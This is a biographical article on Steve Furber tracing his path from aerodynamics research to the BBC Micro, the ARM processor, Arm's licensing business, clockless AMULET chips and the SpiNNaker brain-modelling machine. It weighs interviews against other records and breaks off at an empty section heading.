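# Steve Furber: from the BBC Micro and the ARM processor to the SpiNNaker brain-modelling computer

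## From aerodynamics at Cambridge to the BBC Micro

Steve Furber (born 1953) is a British computer engineer. In the 1980s, at the Cambridge company Acorn Computers, he helped design the BBC Micro, a computer that accompanied a BBC television series and was used in British schools and homes. He then designed the first ARM processor with his colleague Sophie Wilson. Manufacturers have since made more than 300 billion ARM-powered chips, according to the University of Manchester's short biography *Steve Furber*. From 1990 to 2023 he was ICL Professor of Computer Engineering at Manchester, a chair named after the British computer maker International Computers Limited. There he led the building of SpiNNaker, a million-processor machine for modelling brains. He had no formal training for this work. His first degree was in mathematics and his doctorate in aerodynamics, and he came to electronics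 through a student club.

Most of the evidence about Furber's early years comes from interviews and talks he gave between 2012 and 2023. He is precise about circuits and frank about his mistakes. But he was recalling events from thirty or forty years earlier, and other records show he was wrong on a few points.

### Birds, wasps and jet engines

Furber grew up near Manchester, where his father was an engineer in the nuclear power industry, and went to Manchester Grammar School. In 1970 he was on the British team at the International Mathematical Olympiad in Hungary. "Maths is the only sport I've played for my country," he said in cdyf.me's *Steve's story*, an interview from the week after his retirement in 2023. Anglia Ruskin University's honorary degree citation, *Professor Stephen Furber*, credits him with a bronze medal. The official table, the International Mathematical Olympiad's *12th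 IMO 1970*, neither confirms nor contradicts this, because it matches only two British names to their scores. He probably did win a medal, since a report from that year on the site of the IMO Register (1970) gives the eight British entrants one first prize and six third prizes. If Furber won a third prize, he scored between 19 and 21 out of 40. According to the report, Britain was the only country to send a team without special training.

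Furber entered St John's College, Cambridge, in 1971, took his degree in 1974 and stayed for a further year of mathematics. For that year's project he worked with Sir James Lighthill, who held the Lucasian chair and had become interested in the mathematics of animal flight. Small birds on long journeys alternate between flapping and coasting with their wings folded, and Furber tried to work out what energy advantage this gives them. Lighthill was a theatrical teacher. Furber told Fairbairn (2012), in *Oral History of Steve Furber*, that Lighthill would sit on the front bench of the lecture room and kick imaginary rudder pedals to show how a pilot straightens an aircraft on landing. Lighthill also supplied the mathematics from which Furber's doctorate started.

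That doctorate grew out of research by Torkel Weis-Fogh, a Cambridge zoologist, into how the chalcid wasp flies. The wasp is so small that the stickiness of air strongly affects its flight, and the usual ways of flying do not work. A wing lifts because air circulates around it. When a wing starts to move in open air, that circulation builds up only gradually, as the wing leaves behind an eddy turning the other way, called the starting vortex. The wasp gets lift sooner by clapping its wings together and peeling them apart. Air flows into the widening gap and circulates around both wings at once, in opposite directions, so each wing acts as the other's starting vortex. Lighthill had analysed this mathematically.

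Furber and his supervisor, John Ffowcs Williams, wondered whether a jet engine could use the same trick. The engine's compressor has alternating rows of blades: rotors, which spin, and stators, which stay still. Designers tried to keep the rows from disturbing each other, since the disturbance causes noise and damaging vibration. Furber asked what would happen if designers instead put the rows very close together, so that a passing rotor blade and a stator blade behaved like the wasp's two wings.

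He adapted Lighthill's model to the new geometry. The model treated the fluid as having no viscosity, which is never true of a real fluid but allows flows to be calculated by a long-established method using complex numbers. He then checked the model at Cambridge's Whittle Laboratory, on a rig with one row of rotors and one of stators in a closed circuit of water. Using water kept the experiment small, slow and cheap, whereas in air he would have had to run the blades at close to the speed of sound, at great expense.

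In the abstract of his thesis, *Is the Weis-Fogh principle exploitable in turbomachines?*, Furber wrote, "We think the answer is yes." In the experiment, efficiency improved by 3 per cent and the surge margin, the distance between normal running and the point where the flow through a compressor breaks down, by 10 per cent. The model predicted the measurements well. Some tests on large machines with small gaps between the blades encouraged Furber to think that the figures would carry over, but his experiment had used one pair of blade rows in water, not an engine, and he acknowledged that the engineering difficulties would be "far from trivial". The main difficulty was the small gap, because engines can take in birds and Furber suspected that blades so close together would fail what he called "the flying chicken test". He told Fairbairn that he did not know of any practical use, though researchers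 were still citing the papers occasionally.

A library catalogue lists Furber's thesis, *Is the Weis-Fogh principle exploitable in turbomachines*, under 1979, and the Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Steven Byram Furber* also gives 1979, while his own page at the University of Manchester gives 1980 as the year he received the doctorate. He probably finished the dissertation in 1979 and Cambridge conferred the degree the year after. By then he was already Rolls-Royce Research Fellow at Emmanuel College, a paid post that he held from 1978 to 1981 and used to continue the same research. He told cdyf.me that the mathematics came fairly easily but that he could not tell whether the work was important or would lead anywhere, and he gives that doubt as one probable reason for leaving the field.

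### A hobby with a company attached

His interest in aircraft also led him to computers. He had joined the university gliding club, but after spending Wednesday afternoons on a cold airfield for most of a year, he had flown for a total of only about 54 minutes. A flight simulator seemed a better use of his time, and for that he needed a computer. When he heard that some students were starting the Cambridge University Processor Group, for people who built computers for fun, he went to its first meeting.

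The microprocessor, a computer's central processing unit on a single chip, made such a club possible. Intel had introduced the first in the early 1970s, and by the end of the decade a student could order one from California by credit card, which Furber remembers as frightening. The purists in the group still built their processors from simple logic chips, but Furber told Archives of IT in 2018 that he was one of the "wimps" who bought the processor ready-made. He was soon using his home-made machine to record data from his experiments. He also wrote his thesis on it, using his own text editor, which was liable to fail if he changed too much at once. He printed the thesis on a roll of paper about 200 feet long, using a university printer with one wheel of Roman letters and one of Greek.

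Sophie Wilson, then an undergraduate, was also in the group and took great pleasure in finding the faults in Furber's computer. Hermann Hauser, a physicist at the university, went to the group for technical help with a business he was planning with Chris Curry. Furber thinks Hauser approached him in about 1977. Furber replied that he only did this as a hobby but was willing to try. The timeline in the Centre for Computing History's *Sophie Wilson* dates the company, first called Cambridge Processor Unit Limited, to 5 December 1978. As a funded student and then a research fellow, Furber could not freely take a second job, so he designed things in the evenings and the founders paid him in components.

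Their first contract was for a fruit machine (slot machine) controller, when the trade was replacing electromechanical parts with electronics. The controller used two National Semiconductor microprocessors, and Furber wrote much of the software. Wilson built a circuit to stop the machine paying out when somebody flashed an electronic cigarette lighter next to it. In their later work they mostly swapped roles, with Furber working on hardware and Wilson on software.

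Wilson also designed the company's first computer. In *Steve Furber at VCF 2013*, a talk at a vintage computer festival, Furber recalled that she looked at a kit computer he had helped to prototype in his front room, said she could do better, and came back from the Easter holiday with a new design. Hauser told the magazine PCW (1993) that she was away for a week and returned with a hand-wired prototype and some software for it. The company sold the machine under the trade name Acorn and followed it in March 1980 with the Atom, its first computer in a single box with a proper keyboard.

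### Five days in 1981

The BBC was planning television programmes about computing and wanted a computer to go with them. Curry persuaded BBC staff to look at Acorn, which had little to show. Furber and others had been sketching the Proton, a successor to the Atom with two processors. One was a 6502, the 8-bit chip already in the Atom, which would handle the keyboard and screen, and the other was more powerful. Two processors were too expensive for the BBC, so Acorn offered only the 6502 half, with a connector for adding a second processor later.

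As Furber has often told the story, Hauser telephoned Wilson one weekend to ask whether they could show the BBC a working prototype on Friday, and she said no. Hauser then told Furber that Wilson thought they could. Furber said that in that case he would try, and Hauser rang Wilson back to tell her that Furber had agreed. Furber completed a partial circuit diagram, others helped to wire the board, and he and Wilson looked for faults in the hardware and software together. The prototype started working at about seven on Friday morning, and the BBC party arrived at ten. A model of the case by the industrial designer Allen Boothroyd stood elsewhere in the room, so the visitors could see what the machine would look like as well as what it would do.

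In Retro Isle's *Interview with Sophie Wilson*, Wilson agrees that the Proton prototype did not exist when the BBC announced its visit and that the team had a week to build it. She puts more emphasis than Furber does on Acorn's earlier work. She says that the idea for the Proton predated the Atom, and that the team had tried out all of its software and some of its new hardware on Acorn's earlier rack-mounted systems. She gave Cowlishaw much the same account in 2002, in *The Acorn 6502 Microcomputer Kit An Interview with the Designer*. Furber traces the hardware to a computer he had built at home the year before. The accounts are broadly consistent, and they make the week's work less surprising, because Wilson and Furber were rapidly assembling ideas that each had already tested.

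Furber is probably wrong about the date. He puts the visit and the contract at around Easter, which fell on 19 April in 1981, but according to a history of the machine in The Register (2011), the BBC chose Acorn in February, seven or eight months before it hoped to launch. Biographies also differ over when he joined the company. *Professor Steve Furber CBE*, from BCS, the British professional body for computing, and the University of Manchester's *About the Speaker* both give 1980, while Academia Europaea's *Stephen B. Furber* and his own university page give 1981. Furber's account to Fairbairn settles the question. His fellowship ran to the end of September 1981 and he started full time at Acorn in October, so aerodynamics was still his main job when he designed the BBC Micro.

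### Sharing the memory

A processor does one small step of work at each tick of its clock, an electronic signal that ticks at a fixed rate. The BBC Micro's 6502 ran at 2 megahertz, or two million ticks a second, and at practically every tick it needed access to the memory, to fetch an instruction or to read or write a byte of data. The display needed access too, because the picture was stored in memory as a pattern of bytes that a circuit had to read fifty times a second. In the most detailed modes the picture took up 20 of the 32 kilobytes of working memory, so the display read about a million bytes a second on average, and more in bursts.

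Furber chose memory chips fast enough to serve both the processor and the display without making either wait. The chips could handle four accesses every microsecond, and he gave two to the processor and two to the display. Making the processor wait while the display was reading would have slowed programs down, and giving the display its own memory would have added to the cost.

The gain was in memory bandwidth, the amount of data a processor can move to and from memory each second. The 6502 moves one byte at a time, so its half of the accesses came to two million bytes a second, as much as it could use at that clock speed. The Apple II had already shared its memory in a similar way with a 1 megahertz 6502, and so had Furber's home-built machine. Doubling the speed was the hard part, and it depended on memory chips that Furber told cdyf.me were the first in the country to run at that rate.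 Memory was also the most expensive component in a small computer. Furber and Wilson came to think that a processor should be judged by how fully it used what the customer had paid for, and they applied that view to the ARM.

They also liked the 6502 because it responded quickly to interrupts, signals that make a processor leave its current task to serve a device that cannot wait. A floppy disk drive of the time delivered a byte every 64 microseconds, or every 32 if it packed the data more densely, and a byte was lost if the processor had not collected it before the next one arrived. On an interrupt, the processor finishes the current instruction, saves its place, runs a short routine to fetch the byte and returns to its earlier task. The longest ordinary 6502 instruction takes seven clock cycles, or 3.5 microseconds in the BBC Micro, which left plenty of time to fetch the byte.

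### Twelve thousand, and then a million and a half

Acorn released the machine on 1 December 1981, and Furber remembers the first customers receiving theirs in January. The BBC had been confident of selling 12,000. Acorn had more orders than that before it shipped any, and eventually sold about 1.5 million. Furber puts sales of the original design at around a million. When he, Wilson and their colleague Chris Turner gave a talk at the Institution of Electrical Engineers in London, about three times as many people came as the hall could hold, some by coach from Birmingham.

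Sales on that scale are weak evidence of the merits of one engineer's circuit. Furber's own explanation starts with the BBC's name, which reassured people who were not hobbyists. Many small British firms were selling home computers, and any of them might go out of business within the year. Acorn was as small and fragile as the rest, he said in his 2013 talk. He also credits the wide range of connectors, which came out of long arguments with the BBC's team, and above all BBC BASIC, the programming language that Wilson wrote for the machine.

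Furber is less comfortable about his own part. He had never designed anything for mass production, and parts of the circuit were "extremely close to the edge". He worried most about the wires that carried data to and from the processor. These had about four times the load that the 6502's makers specified. He was relieved and quite surprised that most of the machines kept working.

Heat caused more visible trouble. The BBC insisted on an old-fashioned linear power supply, because the more efficient switching kind operates at radio frequencies and might interfere with broadcasts. The linear supply overheated in the cramped case, and the BBC dropped the requirement early in production. Two of the 102 chips on the board also overheated. One handled video and the other the cassette and serial connections, and both were customisable chips from Ferranti, while the other hundred were standard parts.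 Acorn solved the problem by having the American firm VLSI Technology make cooler versions. Furber had been mainly responsible for getting the two chips to work, and they were the first he had helped design.

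## The ARM processor and Furber's part in it

By 1983 the BBC Micro's success had expanded Acorn from a few dozen people to about 400, and Furber and Wilson were looking for a processor for its successor. The industry was moving from 8-bit processors like the 6502 to 16-bit ones. The team used the BBC Micro's second-processor connector to build prototypes around several of the chips on sale, but didn't like any of them.

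### Two complaints about the 16-bit chips

One complaint was that the new chips were slow to respond to interrupts. Furber gave cdyf.me the example of National Semiconductor's 32016, which had an instruction that divided one number in memory by another and stored the result in memory. The instruction took 360 clock cycles, or 60 microseconds at 6 megahertz, and the processor could not respond to an interrupt until it finished.

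At single density, a floppy disk drive delivered a byte every 64 microseconds. If a byte arrived just as a division began, the processor had 4 microseconds, or 24 cycles, after the division finished to collect it before the next one arrived. At double density the gap between bytes was only 32 microseconds, so at least one byte would be lost during the division. Acorn would have had to add extra circuitry to handle the disk, which the 6502 had never needed.

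The other complaint was about memory bandwidth, because neither the 32016 nor its rival, the Motorola 68000, could take in data as fast as ordinary memory chips could supply it. In The Register's *ARM creators Sophie Wilson and Steve Furber* (2012), Wilson says that with memory 16 or 32 bits wide Acorn could have built a system running at 16, 20 or even 30 megabytes a second. The BBC Micro's processor used two megabytes a second. With either the 32016 or the 68000, a customer would be paying for memory speed that the processor could not use. Furber says in Gazettabyte's *Professor Steve Furber* that this "struck us as just wrong".

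### RISC, and a bungalow in Phoenix

Early in 1983, Hauser gave Furber and Wilson some papers on instruction sets from the University of California, Berkeley, and from Stanford. An instruction set is the list of basic operations a processor can carry out. Most designers were then making instruction sets richer, so that a single instruction, such as the 32016's divide instruction, did more of the work of a line of high-level code.

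David Patterson's group at Berkeley and John Hennessy's at Stanford took the opposite approach, the reduced instruction set computer, or RISC. It has few, simple, fast instructions, which the compiler combines into complex operations. RISC dealt with both of Acorn's complaints. Because the instructions are short, an interrupt never has to wait long for one to finish, and a processor that finishes an instruction on almost every cycle can keep its memory busy. RISC processors were also much easier to design. Classes of graduate students had produced reasonably competitive ones in about a year.

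Even so, Furber and Wilson thought of processor design as a black art. They had visited National Semiconductor's design centre in Israel, which Wilson remembers as a huge building with thousands of engineers. Furber recalls that the company was on about the eighth revision of the 32016 and still had not removed all the bugs.

In October 1983 they went to Phoenix, Arizona, to see the Western Design Center, where Bill Mensch was working on a successor to the 6502. They expected shiny offices and found a bungalow in the suburbs. A few experienced engineers were designing the chip, largely on Apple II computers, and local schoolchildren drew parts of the layout in their summer holidays. Furber told Fairbairn that he came home saying if these people could design a microprocessor, maybe Acorn could too.

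Mensch remembers the visit differently. He told The Register that his visitors wanted a 32-bit processor, that he would not start one until he had finished the chip he was working on, and that they left "upset" and decided to do it themselves. Both accounts may be true, but work towards the ARM began before the trip to Phoenix. Wilson had been drafting instruction sets since earlier in the year, and Hauser had already hired three chip designers and bought design software, without having a chip for them to work on. The visit persuaded Furber and Wilson to turn an experiment into a proper project.

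The team still expected to fail, because anyone could read the RISC papers and Furber assumed that a large manufacturer would soon use the idea and outcompete Acorn. Even then, he reasoned, the team would at least have learned enough to choose its next processor well.

### Who designed what

Wilson designed the instruction set. According to the Centre for Computing History, Hauser liked to say that IBM had spent months simulating instruction sets on mainframes while "Sophie did it all in her brain". She had written Acorn's BASIC interpreters and knew which operations a high-level language relies on, and she used that knowledge to adapt the Californian ideas. Like the Berkeley design, hers did all its arithmetic in registers, which are small stores inside the processor, and used separate instructions to move data to and from memory. She left out Berkeley's register windows, which gave each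 part of a program its own set of registers.

Furber designed the microarchitecture, the internal organisation that lets a chip carry out its instruction set. At first he worked on paper, sketching an arrangement of parts, then going through Wilson's instructions and colouring in what happened in each phase of every instruction. When something did not work, he scrapped the sketch and began again.

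He settled on a three-stage pipeline, which fetches each instruction from memory, decodes it to find out what it requires, and executes it. A simpler design would finish all three steps before starting the next instruction. In the ARM, separate parts of the chip do the three steps at the same time, so while one instruction is executing, the chip is decoding the next and fetching the one after that. Each instruction still takes at least three cycles, but in a run of simple instructions one finishes every cycle. The gain disappears briefly when a program jumps to a different place, because the processor has to discard the two instructions it has already started and refill the pipeline.

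Furber then wrote a reference model, a program that behaved as the finished chip should. The model and everything needed to run it came to about 850 lines of BBC BASIC. He found the code decades later on a floppy disk in his garage. He also wrote a description of two or three pages for each block of the chip, such as the arithmetic unit. The three chip designers turned these descriptions into circuits and a physical layout.

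Sources from both sides of the partnership agree on this division. The Royal Society's *Dr Sophie Wilson CBE FREng FRS* credits Wilson with the instruction set, and the catalogue entry for the Computer History Museum's *Wilson, Sophie oral history* (2012) calls her and Furber the chief architects. Gazettabyte describes Furber more loosely as the man who architected the processor. Engineers usually use "architecture" to mean the instruction set, as Furber does himself, and the instruction set was Wilson's.

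VLSI Technology, which had supplied the design software, also made the chip. Acorn's engineers did the final checks at VLSI's Munich office in January 1985. The chips arrived on the morning of 26 April 1985, about 18 months after the project had started in earnest. The team fixed one or two faults in the test board, and by the afternoon the processor was running BBC BASIC. It had 25,000 transistors and had taken, by Furber's estimate, 10 or 12 person-years of work. To his surprise, the big manufacturers had still not brought out a RISC processor.

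### More from the same memory

Acorn went straight from 8-bit to 32-bit processors because a 32-bit processor can move twice as much data at a time as a 16-bit one. Furber and Wilson also found a cheap way to make the memory faster.

A memory chip of the time held its data in a grid. To read a location, the computer selected a row and then a column. If the next location was in the same row, the computer could skip selecting the row and read it much sooner. Processors often read consecutive locations, since a program's instructions are mostly stored one after another. The ARM therefore signalled on one of its pins when the next address followed the current one, and the circuit that controlled the memory used the faster access.

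Furber estimates that the idea increased bandwidth by about 50 per cent and required one pin and perhaps half a dozen logic gates. If a fast access takes half as long as a slow one, for example, bandwidth rises by 50 per cent when two of every three accesses are fast. The idea seemed so obvious at the time that Acorn did not patent it, which Furber now thinks may have been a mistake.

He told cdyf.me that the ARM was 25 times faster than the BBC Micro because it had 25 times the memory bandwidth. The bandwidth figure looks too high. The processor in Acorn's first ARM computer ran at 8 megahertz and transferred four bytes per access, so it could move at most 32 million bytes a second, or 16 times what the 6502 used. Some programs may well still have run 25 times faster, because a 32-bit processor can add two large numbers in one instruction where an 8-bit processor needs several.

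### A tenth of a watt

The ARM later became valuable in mobile phones because it used so little power. Acorn, however, was designing a mains-powered desktop computer, and it limited the chip's power to save money. A plastic package was much cheaper than a ceramic one but lost heat less easily, so a chip in plastic could use no more than about one watt. The design software could not predict power consumption accurately, so to be safe the team worked with what Furber calls "Victorian engineering margins". The finished chip used less than a tenth of a watt.

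In the first test, a meter on the chip's power supply read zero. Wilson told The Register that the test board had a fault and was supplying no current, and that the processor was running on leakage from the circuits around it. She calls the low power "a complete accident". Furber told Fairbairn that it was "to some degree serendipitous" but not accidental, which seems the better description. The team had set a power limit and taken great care to stay under it, and a chip with so few transistors was unlikely to need much power. The team was lucky that the result was ten times better than the target, and that a market for battery-powered devices was about to appear.

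### From the ARM1 to the ARM3

Acorn was in financial trouble by then. It had launched a cheaper version of the BBC Micro, the Electron, and unsold machines piled up in warehouses when the home computer market collapsed. The Italian manufacturer Olivetti invested in Acorn in February 1985 and controlled it by the end of the year. Furber says that nobody told Olivetti about the ARM before the purchase, and that its managers did not know what to do with it when they found out.

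The first processor, the ARM1, went on sale only as part of a £4,500 add-on to the BBC Micro for software developers. A complete computer needed three more chips, to control the memory, the video, and the input and output. Furber led the design of the memory controller, and Tudor Brown and Mike Muller, who both later held senior posts at Arm, led the other two. The three chips took another two years, and by then the team had a second version of the processor, the ARM2. In 1987 Acorn launched the Archimedes, which used all four chips and cost just under £900. Furber remembers it as the fastest computer around for quite some time. It was among the most powerful home computers, though some much more expensive workstations were faster.

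For the ARM3 the team added a cache, a small, fast memory on the processor chip that keeps copies of recently used instructions and data. The clock ran two and a half times as fast as before, but the processor did about five times as much work in an Archimedes. In the Archimedes, as in the BBC Micro, the processor and the display shared the same memory, and by the time of the ARM2 they were competing for access to it. The rest of the gain came from reducing this competition, because the ARM3 read many of its instructions and data from the cache and left main memory free for the display more of the time.

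Furber was particularly pleased with the ARM3, which he oversaw as a manager while Alasdair Thomas led the detailed design. The last ARM that Furber worked on closely was the ARM2aS, a very compact version for Hauser's new venture, the Active Book Company. The company changed direction, and the chip never went into a product.

### Why royalties were not enough

By the end of the 1980s Acorn was selling mainly to British schools, and government budgets fixed the size of that market each year. The cost of keeping the processor competitive was rising. During Furber's last two years at Acorn, he and the technical director drew up business plans for moving the ARM into a separate company, which would license the design to chip makers and collect a royalty on each chip they sold.

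None of the plans worked. The ARM would be only a small part of somebody else's chip, so the royalty would be small and the company would have to sell millions. "Nobody could imagine selling such numbers," he told Gazettabyte. The money would also arrive late, because a customer might spend years developing a chip and a product before selling any, and the new company would have engineers to pay from the start.

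Furber left for the University of Manchester in August 1990. A month or two later, Apple approached Acorn. Apple had been using ARM processors in prototypes since 1986 and wanted one for the Newton, its handheld computer, but was uneasy about depending on a competitor. Acorn had been trying to shed the cost of the ARM for a couple of years and readily agreed to a joint venture. That November, Acorn, Apple and VLSI Technology founded the company now called Arm. Apple took 43 per cent, for a reported $1.5 million. Most of Furber's old team moved to the new company, but Wilson stayed at Acorn.

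Robin Saxby, whom the founders brought in to run the company, made its finances work. He kept the royalties but also charged each customer a licence fee at the outset, which Furber describes as paying to "join the club". The fee brought in cash while customers were still developing their products, before the royalties began.

Arm still depends on both royalties and licensing. In the year to March 2026 it earned $2.61 billion from royalties and $2.31 billion from licensing (Arm, 2026). Hsiao (2026) reports in *Arm's quarterly revenue rises 27% as licensing outpaces smartphone-weighed royalties* that licensing accounted for most of the growth in the quarter to September. Furber was right that the royalty on each chip would be small, but he and his colleagues had not imagined how many chips would be sold. 凤凰网's *Arm第二财季营收14.43亿美元增27%，GAAP净利润降45%* (2026), a Chinese news report on the same results,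 gives royalties of $670 million for a quarter in which customers reported shipping more than 10 billion chips, which is less than seven cents a chip.

### How much of the success is Furber's

The latest total on Arm's website is more than 375 billion chips. In 2008 Hauser put the total at just over ten billion, and Arm's customers now exceed that number in three months.

Comparing Acorn with Arm helps to separate the merits of the design from those of the business. Acorn had a working ARM processor for five years before Arm existed and sold it in a computer that Furber calls "a fair success", but its business stagnated. Arm started with much the same technology and many of the same engineers, but it had Apple's name behind it, a different way of charging and customers across the electronics industry.

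Furber and Wilson can claim more credit for how well the design suited those customers. In the 1990s manufacturers began to put whole systems on a single chip, and a small processor left room for everything else. Phone makers also needed low power consumption. Furber and Wilson had made the ARM small and low-power, although they had been trying to build a cheap desktop computer. They wanted to reach a lot of people, and Wilson says in TechRadar's *From a small Acorn to 37 billion chips* that the team's slogan was "MIPS for the masses", by which she meant plenty of processing power for everybody.

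Later engineers changed the design a great deal. Arm introduced a new 64-bit instruction set in 2011, so the claim in the introduction to the cdyf.me interview that every Arm chip uses the ARM1's architecture goes too far. Furber said he was "a long way from believing that it's all down to me." He told Fairbairn that none of the rest would have happened if the team had botched the first chip, but he thinks the ARM's success depends "even more" on how Saxby ran the company in the 1990s, on the former colleagues who carried the technology forward, and on the thousands of people who have worked on it since.

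### Arm's owners

Furber has watched Arm from outside the company since 1990 and has disliked some of what he has seen. The Japanese technology investor SoftBank bought Arm for $31 billion in 2016. Four years later, the American chip maker Nvidia announced that it would buy Arm from SoftBank for $40 billion, as Pratty (2020) reports in *Cofounder warns Arm takeover by Nvidia would be a "disaster"*.

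In his 2023 interview Furber said he understood the reasons for the sale to SoftBank but did not think it was a good move. Arm's customers compete with one another, and in his view its business depends on its independence, as "the kind of Switzerland of the technology world". SoftBank did not compete directly with those customers, but it had interests of its own, and Furber thought it had never really known what to do with Arm. Nvidia did compete with them directly, so he thought selling to Nvidia "would have been an even worse idea". Hauser had called the Nvidia deal a "disaster" when it was announced, and had warned of British job losses and an Nvidia monopoly.

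The sale fell through, and SoftBank floated Arm in New York in September 2023. Furber doubted that the choice of stock exchange mattered much, because more than half of Arm's staff were still in Britain. He added that he was a technologist and no great entrepreneur. His argument about independence is plausible, but because the Nvidia deal failed, nobody knows whether customers would have left.

In March 2026, after 35 years of licensing designs for others to build, Arm introduced the first production chip of its own, a processor for data centres. This was a step towards competing with its customers, as Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia all have Arm-based processors for the same market.

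## Research at Manchester: clockless processors and SpiNNaker

Furber told cdyf.me that Olivetti had been running Acorn on financial lines since the mid-1980s and it was getting harder to do interesting things there. His new department had a long history of building machines. Freddie Williams and Tom Kilburn built the first programmed computer at Manchester in 1948, and Kilburn later set up the department.

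Engineers in industry publish little, so Furber wrote a book on RISC processors while still at Acorn, partly to gain some academic respectability. It was expensive and sold few copies. He also brought research money to Manchester, because Acorn let him take part of a European microprocessor project with him. The chair came with a lectureship to fill, which Jim Garside took. Furber credits Garside with the engineering behind much of what the group has built since.

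Furber found his first research topic at a conference in 1989, where he heard a talk on asynchronous, or clockless, design. His group worked on the subject throughout the 1990s.

### Processors without a clock

All the parts of a clocked processor, such as the original ARM, advance together at each clock tick, so the ticks must be far enough apart for the slowest operation to finish. In asynchronous logic, the parts instead signal each other when they are ready. One part puts data on a set of wires, then sends a request signal on a separate wire. The next part stores the data and returns an acknowledge signal, and the first part can then send more data.

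The request signal must not arrive before the data are ready, or the receiving part will store the wrong value. Designers therefore delay the request by about as long as the calculation takes. In the group's adder, the request signal followed the path of the carries, so the delay depended on the numbers being added. Adding 1 to 999 takes longer than adding 1 to 500, because a carry has to pass through every digit. Quick additions could finish early, whereas a clocked adder has to allow time for the slowest one.

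Furber mainly hoped that clockless chips would save energy. A circuit uses energy when its signals change, and the signals in an idle part of a clockless chip do not change. He also expected less radio interference. A clock makes the whole chip draw current in pulses at one frequency, which he described to Gazettabyte as almost the worst thing a chip can do. Without a clock, the radio noise is weaker at any one frequency because it spreads over many.

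The group called its processors AMULET and designed them to run ordinary ARM programs. In *AMULET2e*, a talk to chip designers, Garside (1996) gave the reasons for choosing the ARM. It was a commercial processor with plenty of software, and it had awkward features, such as interrupts, that any practical design would have to handle. It was also one of the leading low-power processors, so it was hard to beat.

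AMULET1 went for manufacture in February 1993. It ran ARM programs correctly, which showed that a complete commercial processor could work without a clock, but it did not save energy. According to the University of Manchester's *The AMULET1 microprocessor*, it was about 70 per cent as fast as a comparable clocked ARM6 and used about the same power. It therefore carried out about 80 million instructions per second for each watt, against 120 million for the ARM6. It also took up twice the area. The designers attributed only about 20 per cent extra area to the clockless control circuits and much of the rest to a more elaborate design. The ARM6 also benefited from being a fourth-generation design.

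The second processor, AMULET2e, was about three times as fast as the first, but the clocked ARMs had improved too. In simulations before manufacture, it ran 38 million instructions per second, compared with 23 million for the clocked ARM710 and 80 million for the newer ARM810. Garside admitted to a "slight loss of ground". Furber, Garside and colleagues called the finished chip's performance competitive in a later paper, *AMULET2e*. That was probably true against the older ARM but not the newer one.

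Furber, Edwards and Garside reported in *AMULET3* that the third processor ran at 100 million instructions per second. They judged it competitive with clocked designs in speed, area and power efficiency, and better on interference. Although they were assessing their own chip, they did not claim that it was more power-efficient than clocked designs. In *The Amulet chips*, Garside, Furber and colleagues identified the processors' ability to stop and start almost instantly as another useful feature.

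AMULET3 nearly reached the market as half of a chip that the group developed for a commercial partner, but the partner went out of business before using it. A bigger obstacle was a change in how companies designed chips. In the late 1990s Arm was moving from finished layouts to descriptions that software could turn into circuits automatically, and the software for clockless circuits was far behind. Doug Edwards was leading work on such a tool, Balsa, in Furber's group, but Furber thought it would take a long time to compete. He told Gazettabyte in 2023 that the tools still lagged.

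AMULET chips were also difficult to test. They gave the right results every time, but the number of instructions they fetched in advance could vary, so engineers could not simply compare their signals with a fixed pattern. Meanwhile, designers of clocked chips increasingly switched off the clock in idle parts, which reduced the advantage of having no clock.

Arm itself developed a clockless processor, the ARM996HS, with Handshake Solutions. The two companies measured its power consumption at 35 per cent of a clocked ARM968E-S's, according to Microprocessor Report's *Can ARM Beat the Clock?* (2006). Although the makers ran this test themselves, it suggests that the saving Furber had wanted was possible, at least in a small processor.

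Furber's group also tried to sell part of its technology. In December 2003 it launched Silistix, a company offering clockless networks to connect the parts of a chip. Furber chaired its technical advisory committee. Silistix stopped trading in 2009, but by then it had become a partner in his next project.

### From inexact memories to neurons

Towards the end of the 1990s Furber won a research grant that required him to go in a new direction. Processors had become a thousand times faster during his career but were still bad at things that people find easy. He decided to work on associative memory, which he had used in caches. Unlike an ordinary memory, which returns whatever is stored at a given address, an associative memory searches all its contents for a match, and it fails if the input is even slightly wrong.

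Furber wanted a memory that would tolerate small errors. He pictured each stored item as a point in a space with many dimensions, where only an input at exactly that point produced an output. To make the memory more tolerant, he had to enlarge each point into a region without letting the regions overlap too much. Neural networks do the same thing, and he told cdyf.me that whichever way his group looked at the problem, "we were reinventing neural networks".

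Furber became interested in spiking neural networks, models in which artificial neurons communicate by brief pulses, as biological neurons do. Designing computers whose structure imitates a nervous system is called neuromorphic computing. Most people in the field built special circuits for neurons and synapses, the connections between them. He began the same way, but the models kept changing as biologists learned more. During a sabbatical in 2004–05, after three years as head of department, he spent two months at Sun's laboratories in California looking at plans for supercomputers. There he decided to use general-purpose processors, so that researchers could change the model by changing the software.

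Programmable processors are slower and use more energy than special-purpose circuits. In BrainScaleS, a machine at Heidelberg, each neuron has its own electronic circuit and runs thousands of times faster than a real one. Furber gave up that speed for flexibility, and in 2023 he still thought he had chosen correctly.

### One spike through the machine

The new machine was called SpiNNaker, short for Spiking Neural Network Architecture. Each chip has 18 small clocked ARM processors, called cores. In the original plan, a core updated its neurons every millisecond. In a common model, a neuron's voltage drifts towards a resting level, and incoming spikes push it up or down. If the voltage crosses a threshold, the neuron sends a spike and the voltage resets.

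The core sends the spike as a small packet of data containing little more than the identity of the neuron that fired. A router on the chip looks up this identity in a table, which lists the cores and neighbouring chips that need a copy. The chip has six neighbours, each with its own router, so a packet can spread across the machine. The routers copy the packet where the paths divide, so the core does not need to send a separate one to every destination.

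When a packet reaches a core, it causes an interrupt, and the core puts it in a queue. The core then fetches a list of the synapses that connect the firing neuron to the core's neurons. The list gives each synapse's target, strength and delay. The core adds the strength to the input that the target will receive after the delay. A single packet can therefore affect many neurons on each core it reaches, and thousands across the machine.

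A neuron in the brain typically connects to about 10,000 others. Nobody could build a separate wire for each connection, but electronic signals travel much faster than nerve impulses, so many connections can share one wire. *Real-Time Cortical Simulation on Neuromorphic Hardware* (Rhodes, Peres and colleagues, 2019) gives a delay of half a microsecond at each router, so a packet can pass through many chips and still arrive within a millisecond.

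A team of five took about five years to design the chip, which has 100 million transistors. They went straight to full production without another trial run, a gamble that Furber put at about £125,000, and the first chips arrived in 2010. The complete machine has 48 chips on each of 1,200 boards:

18 cores × 48 chips × 1,200 boards = 1,036,800 cores

In a machine this size some parts are always broken, so the hardware and software have to work around them. Rhodes and colleagues used a 12-board machine on which 10,085 of the 10,368 cores were available.

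### A square millimetre of cortex

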